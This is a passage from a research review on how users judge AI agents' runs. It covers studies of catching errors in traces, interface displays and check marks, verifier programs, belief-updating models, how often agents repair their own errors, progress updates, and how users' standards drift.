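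They reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of the intact chains. A verdict of "no error" was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely for an intact chain as for one with a missing step, and about 2.7 times as likely as for one with a contradiction.

These were short, finished texts on moral questions, not agent runs, and everyone had been asked outright whether there was an error. A user following an agent gets no such prompt, but she may know the subject, which would help her see what is missing. The result still fits the recipe task in the previous section, where the agent skipped part of the website and left a file that looked complete.

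Software that reviews agents' work seems to have a related difficulty. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to judge whole solutions and, as a by-product, got better at finding the first wrong step. It reports smaller and less consistent gains for agent runs than for mathematics. The paper's explanation is that judging a mathematical answer usually means checking every line of the derivation, whereas an agent can fail by omitting an action or gathering too little evidence, without taking a clearly invalid step.

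### When the process gives an error away

In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, six participants also used the agent's process to find a mistake or to see that the evidence was insufficient. One noticed that the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewer had a child, which the task required. Another compared the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken and double-checked wherever the two differed.

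Both of these participants had an idea of what the process should contain before comparing it with what the agent had done. This is harder than reading a list of steps and finding each one sensible. It also works best for people who know how to do the task, such as the experienced Overcooked players who went straight to the important moments of a game.

An unexpected step is a good reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove the answer is wrong, since agents sometimes reach right answers by odd routes. The process alone is often not enough to judge the answer, and every participant in the second study found at least one task where they could not tell from the process whether the answer was correct.

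Hiding the process from users would not solve the problem either. Participants got lost when a display separated the result from the steps behind it. One said that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, and that this was hard to judge when a display reversed the order of the steps.

### Three displays compared

The same study compared three ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in sequence. A citation display gave the answer and a short justification, with underlined phrases that users could click to see the supporting screenshots. A third display listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with ticks beside those the agent had met. The researchers prepared all three by hand from runs of a web agent using GPT-4o. Users could always see the full trace as well.

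| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Users judged wrong answers least accurately with the flowchart, the display that focused most on the process (9 right verdicts out of 23), and most accurately with the display that focused most on the result (15 out of 23). The third display fell in between, with 12. This pattern would be expected if a reasonable-looking process leads people to accept wrong answers, but the comparison can't establish that, because the tasks differed between displays and the flowchart may have had the harder errors.

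The extra time is another possible explanation. With the list of requirements and assumptions, participants spent the most time on wrong answers and consulted the original trace most often: eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The list may have helped by making people think about the result, or by confusing them enough that they went back to the evidence. One participant found the list unintuitive and said they mainly had to check the whole run themselves.

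On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four options but expected it to be the best for checking because of its detail.

### More confidence, but no more errors caught

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around the requirements and assumptions and tested it in a controlled study. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers from real runs of the agent, which now used GPT-5. They saw four answers with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace, and the other four with the trace plus highlights, links, a short summary, a list of assumptions, and a list of requirements that the display marked as met, unknown or contradicted. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and the tasks paired with each, which removes the main weakness of the earlier comparison.

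Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two verdicts out of 48. The published averages are enough to work out where those two verdicts came from.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
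| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants caught no more errors in total with the new display. Their accuracy rose slightly, but only because they rejected fewer correct answers. They rejected wrong answers faster, in about 230 seconds on average instead of 271, though the data are also compatible with no effect on speed.

The effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so lower confidence was some sign that an answer needed rechecking. With the new display, this gap disappeared. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* similarly rated code highly when they had missed its defects.

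With only twelve people, these results are uncertain. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. They counted 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. They gave each estimate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

For accuracy, g was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could make people's judgement anywhere from moderately worse to much better. The study found no clear improvement, but it did not rule one out.

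Among those who accepted wrong answers, the effect on confidence was g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or extremely large. The estimate rests on eleven ratings for each display, and since only twelve people took part, some must have contributed more than one. Of the nine reported effects, this is the only one whose interval excludes zero. If the display had no effect on anything and the nine comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one such result. This study does not establish the rise in confidence, but the effect is plausible and deserves a larger study.

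The set-up could have hidden a real benefit. Participants knew that their job was to judge the answers, and they could use a browser, so many did the task themselves. The researchers suggest that this may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several participants said they would not put in this much effort in everyday life, where a quick look at the requirements might have more influence, for better or worse.

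### Check marks and what might work better

The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks contributed to the misplaced confidence, but did not test the marks separately from the rest of the display.

If an agent's trace wrongly records that three items are in the cart, a summary and a check mark based on that trace will repeat the error. A user who has already read the trace learns nothing from the check mark, because it would appear whether or not the claim was true. But she may feel that the trace, the summary and the check mark have each confirmed the order separately. One participant in the controlled study felt that the results were correct because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Another objected that a check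 mark looks completely certain.

The wording of an account can have a similar effect. In the study by Park and colleagues, readers' odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower with confident phrasing than with neutral phrasing. The phrasing barely changed how much people said they trusted the model, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the problem.

A check mark would be more informative if it were based on separate evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that judges finished runs this way. It first writes a list of criteria from the user's request alone, because the researchers had found that a model that writes the criteria and scores the run in one go tailors the criteria to what the agent did. The program then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run both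 with and without them, to expose claims that the images don't support. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the program goes by the screenshot.

The program also gives separate verdicts on how well the agent worked and whether the user got what she asked for. If an agent finds the right product but a login page stops it from adding the product to the cart, it gets full credit for its work but fails on the outcome. Rosset and colleagues report that their program wrongly accepted between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two older systems. They measured these rates against human labels, so any errors that the human judges missed affect the rates too. The rates also describe the program's verdicts, not the judgements of a user who sees them.

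*ReUseIt* (2025) proposes the more modest option of alerting the user when the agent's summary does not match the state of the page. This would have caught the missing item in the pizza order, but it can't catch an error that appears in both the page and the summary.

A display could also include reasons the answer might be wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on single answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, not on agent runs. Participants knew the basics of these subjects but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

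| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell which are correct. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers but no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy of 60.4% was the same as that of people who saw the two-sided arguments. The two-sided group did accept the fewest wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points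 could easily be chance.

Participants' reactions to individual explanations are better evidence of the danger. When they found the model's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of those were wrong. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged more accurately overall (67% against 56%).

Many participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted a display to show what the agent had looked for and failed to find. The controlled study's display did this by marking some requirements as unknown. One participant in the earlier study had praised the requirements list for showing such gaps, because the other two displays gave an impression of confidence that the run did not justify. But such a list can include only the gaps that the agent or its software has recognised. If the agent never considered that local residents might pay less, the list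 will not show the resident's price as missing.

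## How judgements change as evidence arrives

A user who looks at a run several times has to revise a judgement she already holds. Some revisions are warranted because she has new evidence. If she sees the agent enter 181.40 for a hotel bill of 118.40, she should think less of the sheet. Other revisions are unwarranted because the evidence is the same as before. She might think worse of a sheet because she happened to read its oddest line last, or better of it because the agent repeated an earlier claim in smoother prose. In both cases her standard stays fixed. (The section "When the user's standard changes during the run" deals with changed goals.)

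### The belief-adjustment model

Psychologists have studied how the order of evidence affects people's beliefs, mostly with evidence that has nothing to do with AI. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) set out an influential account, the belief-adjustment model, in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*. They proposed that people who receive evidence piece by piece start from their current belief and move it up or down in response to the newest piece:

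Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the belief after the kth piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term s(xₖ) is the person's own rating of that piece, R is the reference point for the rating, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. When people judge whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim, R is zero and the rating runs from −1 to 1. The weight wₖ is then α × Sₖ₋₁ for contradicting evidence and β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for supporting evidence, where α and β are the person's sensitivity to each. The same contradicting evidence therefore lowers a high belief more than a low one, and the same supporting evidence raises a low belief more than a high one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

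Suppose the woman with the receipts now has a finished sheet and gives it a 0.5 chance of being correct. The total agrees with her card statement, which is good news, and a restaurant bill appears under "travel", which is bad news but might have an innocent explanation. In this example, good news closes half the gap between her belief and 1, and bad news halves her belief (α and β are 1, and the ratings are ½ and −½). If she looks at the total first, her belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If she looks at the restaurant bill first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. She ends up thinking the sheet is probably wrong in the first case and probably right in the second, though she has seen the same two facts.

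Under Bayes' rule, the order would make no difference. If the good news is three times as likely when the sheet is correct as when it is wrong, the bad news is three times as likely when the sheet is wrong as when it is correct, and the two are independent given whether the sheet is correct, then the good news multiplies the odds that the sheet is correct by 3 and the bad news multiplies them by ⅓. In either order, the odds return to where they started.

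| Rule and order | Start | After the first piece | After the second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief adjustment, good then bad | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Belief adjustment, bad then good | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Bayes, good then bad | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Bayes, bad then good | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The two rules agree after the first piece of evidence. After the second, belief adjustment gives too much weight to the latest evidence, a pattern psychologists call recency. If good news closes a share g of the gap between the belief and 1, and bad news removes a share b of the belief, the two orders end exactly g × b apart, whatever the starting belief. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Order therefore matters a lot when the evidence on both sides is strong, and hardly at all when it is weak. If all the evidence points the same way, order has no effect. For example, two pieces of good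 news that close a half and a fifth of the gap take a belief of 0.5 to 0.8 in either order.

The timing of the judgement matters too. In the example, the woman revises her belief after each piece of evidence. When people judge only at the end of a short series of simple items, Hogarth and Einhorn expected the first items to count too much. When the items were complex, they expected the last items to count too much, whether people judged after each item or only at the end. A user who judges the agent at every check could therefore reach a different verdict on the same run from one who reads the whole trace afterwards.

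### When order should matter

The order of events during a run is evidence of whether the agent is on track, unlike the order in which a user happens to read two facts about a finished sheet.

Suppose an agent gets the hotel bill wrong at the third receipt and later finds that its running total matches the card statement. The match suggests that it has corrected the bill. If the total had instead matched after the second receipt, before the error, the match would not be evidence about the hotel bill, and the error would probably still stand. The user is therefore right to be more optimistic when the good news comes second. This looks like a recency effect, but the work she is judging has changed between the two observations. She would be wrong only if her verdict depended on whether she read the same trace from the top or from the bottom.

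An early error can also spoil later steps. If the agent uses the wrong exchange rate for the first receipt and applies it to every foreign bill, it may get all twelve lines wrong. The same mistake on the eleventh receipt affects two lines at most.

On the other hand, an early error leaves the agent more time to repair it. With the simplified self-repairing agent from the first section, a sheet that contains an error after the fourth receipt still ends up correct with probability 0.71, compared with 0.25 for a sheet that contains an error after the eleventh. So a late error should sometimes worry the user more than an early one. Which effect is larger depends on how much later steps build on earlier ones and how well the agent repairs errors.

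Horne and Livengood argue more broadly in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that sensitivity to order does not by itself show that a judgement is unreliable.

The order of sources in a chain of reports also matters. Phillips and Hahn, in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, use Bayes' rule to study hearsay in which two witnesses of different reliability swap places. A product creates a similar chain when one program reads a web page and another summarises the first one's notes. Suppose program A misses 40% of the items in a shopping cart but never reports an item that isn't there, while program B misses nothing but reports an absent item as present 20% of the time. If A reads the page and B writes the summary, a report that an item is in the cart is 3.4 times as likely when it is true as when it is false. If they swap roles, the ratio is 5, because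 A then leaves out some of the items that B wrongly reported.

### Tests on people

Researchers have tested the belief-adjustment model many times, but nobody appears to have tested it on people following an AI agent. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency when evidence conflicted, and more of it when the conflicting pieces were further apart in value, as the product g × b would suggest. Recency remained even after participants trained in the task. Much of the other work concerns accountants and auditors, and *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews that literature. Like an agent's user, an auditor judges someone else's work from evidence that arrives in sequence. But auditors have professional training, and the accounts they examine don't change while they read.

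The model also assumes that a person's current belief sums up everything they have seen. In a recent economic experiment, Sarnoff found that participants instead processed signals together. A user who sees a second odd entry may well reinterpret the first, and a model that only adjusts the user's latest belief would not capture this.

The closest test with AI comes from Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people work with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, for 7,200 trials in total. They scripted the answers so that the system had a fixed accuracy on each kind of task. Participants decided whether to accept each answer and learned from the results how accurate the system was. Their beliefs moved in the direction Bayes' rule prescribes, but only about half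 as far.

For example, a user whose starting belief carries as much weight as ten earlier answers, eight of them right, expects 80% accuracy. One wrong answer should lower this to 8/11, or about 73%. If she updates at half the Bayesian rate, her estimate would fall only to about 76%.

The belief-adjustment model is consistent with such caution, since it allows small adjustments. The caution suggests that order matters less than in the worked example, because halving both adjustments cuts the order effect to a quarter. However, Biswas and colleagues tested beliefs about a system's accuracy over separate answers. A user's belief about one continuing run may change faster, because an error in a run, unlike an error in a separate answer, may affect everything after it.

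Participants also carried beliefs from one kind of task to the next. If someone's final belief about accuracy on one task was ten points higher, their starting belief on the next was three to four points higher. Some carryover seems reasonable, since a user who knows nothing about an agent's skill at travel planning can take some guidance from how well it handles grammar, though Biswas and colleagues regard a full reset as the rational response. Because of this carryover, people may begin a run with expectations based on a different kind of work.

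### Errors on easy and hard tasks

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the number and kind of errors matter. The preregistered experiment had an analysed sample of 577 adults in the United States. Participants viewed ten finished attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, predicting before they saw each result whether the tool would succeed. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the ten attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

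Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw them from prompts they wrote. Each success earned 50 cents. Whether they could use the tool depended on how their bid compared with a random price. If they could, they paid that price instead of their bid, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at the observed success rate |
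|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, as the researchers had predicted. The last column shows the reward multiplied by the success rate that participants had seen, which falls by 20 cents from the first row to the last, while the bids fell by only 6 cents. This resembles the cautious updating in the previous experiment, but it isn't a clean comparison because success now depended on participants' own prompts, and people who dislike risk would bid less than the average value.

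Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. This would be a sensible reaction to a human worker. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) explains that someone who fails an easy task probably has low ability and will probably fail harder ones too. AI systems do not reliably follow this pattern, since they can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

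The result does not prove that people ignore the difficulty of a failed task. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of about 5 cents, so they could have missed a smaller effect. In a questionnaire, participants lowered their expectations of AI's usefulness slightly more after errors on easy diagrams, a statistically significant difference. Participants also judged finished diagrams and decided whether to use the tool for later ones. The experiment therefore measured reliance across tasks and can't show how a user reacts when an agent makes a mistake on an easy step halfway through a run.

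### Errors that the agent repairs

Users who see an error during a run still can't be sure whether the agent will succeed, because it may repair the error, as three participants in the cooking game expected.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, October 2026) gives figures on such repairs from 1,259 recorded runs, with no users involved. Three of the agents operated browsers and desktop applications in OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks. The fourth, SeeAct, worked on websites. Two language models independently marked the errors in each run, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as repaired when the record showed that the agent had removed it, or had got past the obstacle it created, without outside help.

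| Model behind the agent | Type of task | Runs | Errors | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Browser and desktop | 304 | 588 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Browser and desktop | 339 | 343 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Browser and desktop | 343 | 271 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 273 | 201 | 33% |

In total, the agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors (52%). The low figure for websites doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at repairs, because the tasks and agent software also differed, and those records had no screenshots to check for repairs. The comparison between the two Claude models is fairer. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64%. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

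The median repair came two steps after the error in the browser and desktop tasks and three steps after it on websites, though the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. A few steps without a repair are therefore evidence that the agent may never make one. In the browser and desktop tasks, agents repaired 55% of errors, and at least half of those repairs came within two steps. If an error remains after two steps, the chance that the agent will ever repair it drops from 55% to at most 38% (0.274 / 0.726). On websites, the chance drops from 33% to about 20% after three steps without a repair. These figures assume that the errors with known timing, which were the large majority, were typical of the rest.

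However, users can't count on the agent to admit the mistake. In 172 of the 725 repaired errors, Duan and colleagues found no point at which the agent visibly recognised the problem. The error went away as the agent kept working. In one example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then picks the right product from what it already knows.

An agent can also repair its errors and still fail the task. Among 727 runs that contained errors, the agent completed the task in 60% of those where it repaired every error, 18% of those where it repaired only some, and 21% of those where it repaired none. One successful repair should therefore reassure the user only if nothing else is wrong.

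Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn within a run from repairing an error. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of a different type. This is plausible, but some types of error may simply be easier to repair than others. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to compare the 76% with the repair rate for errors that followed a failed repair of the same type.

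### Waiting or stepping in

A user who steps in at once may interrupt a repair the agent was about to make, but if she waits, the agent may take many more steps based on the error. Duan and colleagues describe both risks but measured neither, because they never intervened in a run. Their data show how often an error would have disappeared if the user had waited, but not how many tasks a timely correction would have saved or a needless one would have disrupted.

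They did test whether software can predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will repair it. Their program, ReCoF, bases its prediction on the request and up to five recent steps. For the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 72% of the errors that ReCoF predicted would remain did remain, so more than a quarter of its requests for the user's help would have been unnecessary. It identified about 64% of the errors that remained and would have left the user waiting for the agent to repair the rest. Simply asking a language model for the prediction gave about the same share of unnecessary requests and identified 57% of the errors that remained. ReCoF's advantage was larger for the other two agents.

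Even these results make a user's task look easier than it is, because the researchers told every program where the error was. A user has to notice the error first, which people often failed to do in earlier experiments.

Duan and colleagues conclude that people should intervene only on errors the agent is unlikely to repair. This works only if the agent is not about to do something irreversible, such as submitting the claim.

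### Updates while the agent works

A user can revise her forecast during a run only if the agent gives her evidence to base the change on. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) compared an in-car voice assistant that reported its progress with one that stayed silent until it had finished. The 45 participants, all recruited through a car company, sat in a mock-up of a car. Each completed eight tasks, half with updates and half without. In each half, they did some tasks while parked and others while using a mouse to keep a simulated car in its lane. The tasks had either three steps, taking 26 seconds, or six steps, taking 45 seconds.

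In one longer task, the driver asked for a route to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, with a charging stop if the battery ran low. The silent assistant displayed a message that it was planning, then gave a detailed answer at the end. The other assistant reported at five-second intervals that it had found the contact, then the address, then a charger, and ended with a shorter summary. Participants experienced each task as it unfolded, but all the responses and their timing were scripted.

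Participants rated the assistant about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale when it gave updates, although both versions took the same time. This effect was large (1.01 in standardised units). In the same units, user experience improved by 0.54 and trust by 0.38, while reported task load fell by 0.26. Trust rose by about 0.3 points out of seven, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.60, so the gain could be close to zero. Ratings of reliability and trustworthiness increased, but ratings of confidence in the system did not clearly do so.

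All of these are participants' own ratings. Kirmayr and colleagues did not measure whether participants judged the assistant correctly, and told them beforehand that the study was about how the assistant gave feedback, not how well it performed. The script always ended in success, so there were no failures for participants to detect. Participants rated trust only once after each set of four tasks, so the ratings don't show how trust changed within a run.

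It is therefore unclear whether the extra trust was warranted. A driver who hears that the assistant has found Lukas Bergheim can object within seconds if she meant his brother, so she might reasonably trust it more than a silent assistant. But participants may also have trusted it more because the wait felt shorter, which has no bearing on whether the route is right. Repeating the experiment with an assistant that sometimes picks the wrong contact could separate these explanations. If updates help drivers judge the route, trust should fall when an update reveals a mistake, and drivers should catch more wrong routes before setting off than they would without updates.

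In interviews afterwards, participants said the assistant would not need to tell them as much once it had consistently produced good results. They still wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, and most wanted it to check with them before steps where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as sending an email. Many were happy for it to choose a fast-food stop without checking.

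## When the user's standard changes during the run

A user can judge the same work differently without learning anything new about it, because she has changed her mind about what she will accept. Suppose she asks an agent to list twelve receipts by date, and it does. She looks at the sheet and approves it, but a minute later decides she would rather group the receipts by client. The sheet now needs more work, even though its entries haven't changed and she has found no errors.

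Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw users' standards change during their live runs. Five of the twelve participants added items to an order after seeing the menu, and three changed the format of the output they had asked for. When the restaurant's website had technical problems, another participant changed the task to making a table comparing several vendors. Three participants, including the one who accepted five of the six tuna recipes, saw no need to fix minor inaccuracies.

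The disagreement over how to price the aquarium's days shows that there was no single standard from the start, although it isn't an example of one person's standard changing.

These observations cover twelve people, so they show that users' standards change but not how often. People trying out a new product on set tasks may also change their goals more freely than people actually ordering dinner.

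### Criteria drift

Criteria drift is a change in a person's standard caused by looking at outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named it in *Who Validates the Validators?* They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic tests for a language model's output. Nine practitioners who had built on such models used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud.

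In the standard task, a model had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each one. It had been instructed not to extract hashtags. Participants chose criteria and graded finished outputs, rather than runs, as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for tests that agreed with their grades.

Grading outputs changed participants' criteria in two ways. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not thought of. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to decide whether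 the rule against hashtags covered this.

Shankar and colleagues describe how people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. A rule stated in words leaves some cases undecided, and people often don't notice such a case until they meet one. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Recorded grades can therefore hide some of the change in a person's criteria.

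Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle even if they graded for longer, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs, and a different model would produce different ones. Their sessions were too short to test this. The 100 tweets also gave participants more chances to meet a case they had not considered than most single runs do, although any new receipt in a sheet of receipts can also raise such a case, on a smaller scale.

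### Evidence since 2024

Some later work builds on criteria drift without testing it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for steering how language models score data, treats this drift as a reason to derive criteria from examples instead of asking for them in advance. In *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026), practitioners who build agents said that evaluating an agent can produce new requirements, and one argued that defining the requirements should be the same activity as defining the evaluation criteria.

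Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, came closer to a test by asking 63 researchers to rate seven research ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was written by a person and was the same on both occasions, though participants did not know it would return.

The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the group did not clearly become more lenient. Individual ratings were only moderately consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. The researchers calculated that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than ordinary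 inconsistency.

The title refers to drift, but people who kept the same standard and applied it unevenly could have produced the same numbers. Zhang and colleagues also found that the weight participants gave to originality, feasibility, clarity and other qualities stayed stable, which is evidence against a change in what they valued. A changed verdict therefore does not by itself show that the user's standard changed. The tweet-grading study provides better evidence of such a change, because participants said which criterion they had changed and how.

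Users can also change their judgement because they have new evidence about an answer, even if their standard stays the same. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated a chatbot's answers during normal use and again about 44 hours later. Some changed a rating because they had tried the advice, and others because they had checked it against another source.

No study appears to have recorded people's standards before, during and after an agent's run, which is what a direct test would need.

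### Why people find out what they want by looking

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) offers a psychological explanation for such changes. Slovic argues that people facing complex or unfamiliar choices construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". His main evidence is that people rank the same options differently when a researcher asks in a different way.

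In one experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. One pair consisted of a fairly safe bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, and a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. On average, both are worth 9 chips:

11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9

2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9

People split about equally when asked to choose between the safe bet and the long shot. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic explains that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the probabilities. If people had consulted a fixed ranking of the bets, their choices and prices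 would have agreed.

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a later book also called *The Construction of Preference*, stress that people may use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. An agent's output is one such cue for its user. Someone who asks for a hotel near a conference mentions what occurs to her as she types. If the agent returns three hotels and their breakfast hours, she may start to care about breakfast hours. This extends the theory to a setting the experiments did not cover, but it fits what participants did when they saw the menu.

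The theory also suggests that users who have done a task many times and received feedback on it will change their standard least. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated these inconsistencies in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties. Someone who files expenses every month and hears from the finance office about each mistake should therefore have a steadier standard than someone planning a first trip to Japan.

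### Four kinds of change

How seriously a user should take her new standard depends on where it came from.

While reading the sheet, the woman may have remembered a requirement she never stated, such as her employer's rule that foreign bills be converted at the rate on the day of payment. That rule applied all along, so her earlier "looks fine" was mistaken, even if the agent did everything she asked. The new standard should replace the old one for every line, including those she has already approved. Similarly, a participant in the tweet-grading study discovered "some rules that aren't included in the prompt" while grading.

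A user who asks an agent to order a pizza, then sees the menu and adds fries, has formed a new preference rather than remembered an old one. Her earlier judgement that the order was right was correct at the time, and if she now counts the missing fries as the agent's error, she will underrate the agent. The agent should follow the new preference from then on, but how much weight that preference deserves depends on which options she saw. If the agent showed her only the first page of the menu, the second page might change her mind again.

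A user can also lower the standard to avoid effort. A file with five of the six tuna recipes fails the request for all of them, so a user who first called it incomplete was right. Accepting it may still be sensible if she only needs an idea for dinner. Submitting eleven of twelve receipts is less sensible, since she will lose the money for the twelfth. A fair test is whether she would have agreed to the lower standard at the start if she had known how much work the last item would take. If not, she is probably just tired of the task. The comments of the participant who accepted five recipes don't show whether effort mattered. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is just as ambiguous, because the first rule may have been too strict or the participants may have settled for what the model could do.

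Finally, she may adopt the agent's choice as her own. Suppose the agent puts every hotel breakfast under lodging, which she had left open. After reading several such lines, she would call a separate line for breakfast an error. Her earlier judgement was neither right nor wrong on this point, because she had no standard for it. The new standard deserves little weight, since she might have grown just as used to the opposite choice. This is harmless if her employer accepts both versions. If the employer has a rule, she needs to look it up, because she is now judging the sheet by a standard she picked up from it.

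No study of agents has isolated this fourth case, though a participant in the second Magentic-UI study worried that citations from agents "force us to think in the same way". Research on other decisions makes it plausible. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. A user could therefore take a break and look again before doing anything irreversible. Preferences she formed on seeing a menu may also fade by then, though a rule set by her employer will still apply.

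Observers may find it hard to tell why a user's standard has changed. A user who tells the agent to leave breakfast under lodging may have remembered a rule, wanted to save herself some work, or got used to seeing it there, and she may not know which.

### Would better questions at the start prevent this?

Users' standards may change mainly because agents start work too soon, and a few good questions might settle most matters in advance. Six participants in the live Magentic-UI study liked the agent's clarifying questions and wanted more. One participant looking for restaurants wished it had asked about their budget and whether they were vegan.

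Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested this idea with 24 people who worked with a spreadsheet agent on open-ended tasks. Each person used the agent with and without a Plan Mode, in which it read the workbook, asked clarifying questions and presented a plan of up to seven steps for the user to edit. With Plan Mode, participants conveyed more of their requirements by answering questions and refined less afterwards. Clarifying questions can therefore bring forward some changes that users would otherwise make later. But the finished workbooks did not differ notably, so participants without a plan seem to have reached a similar result by revising.

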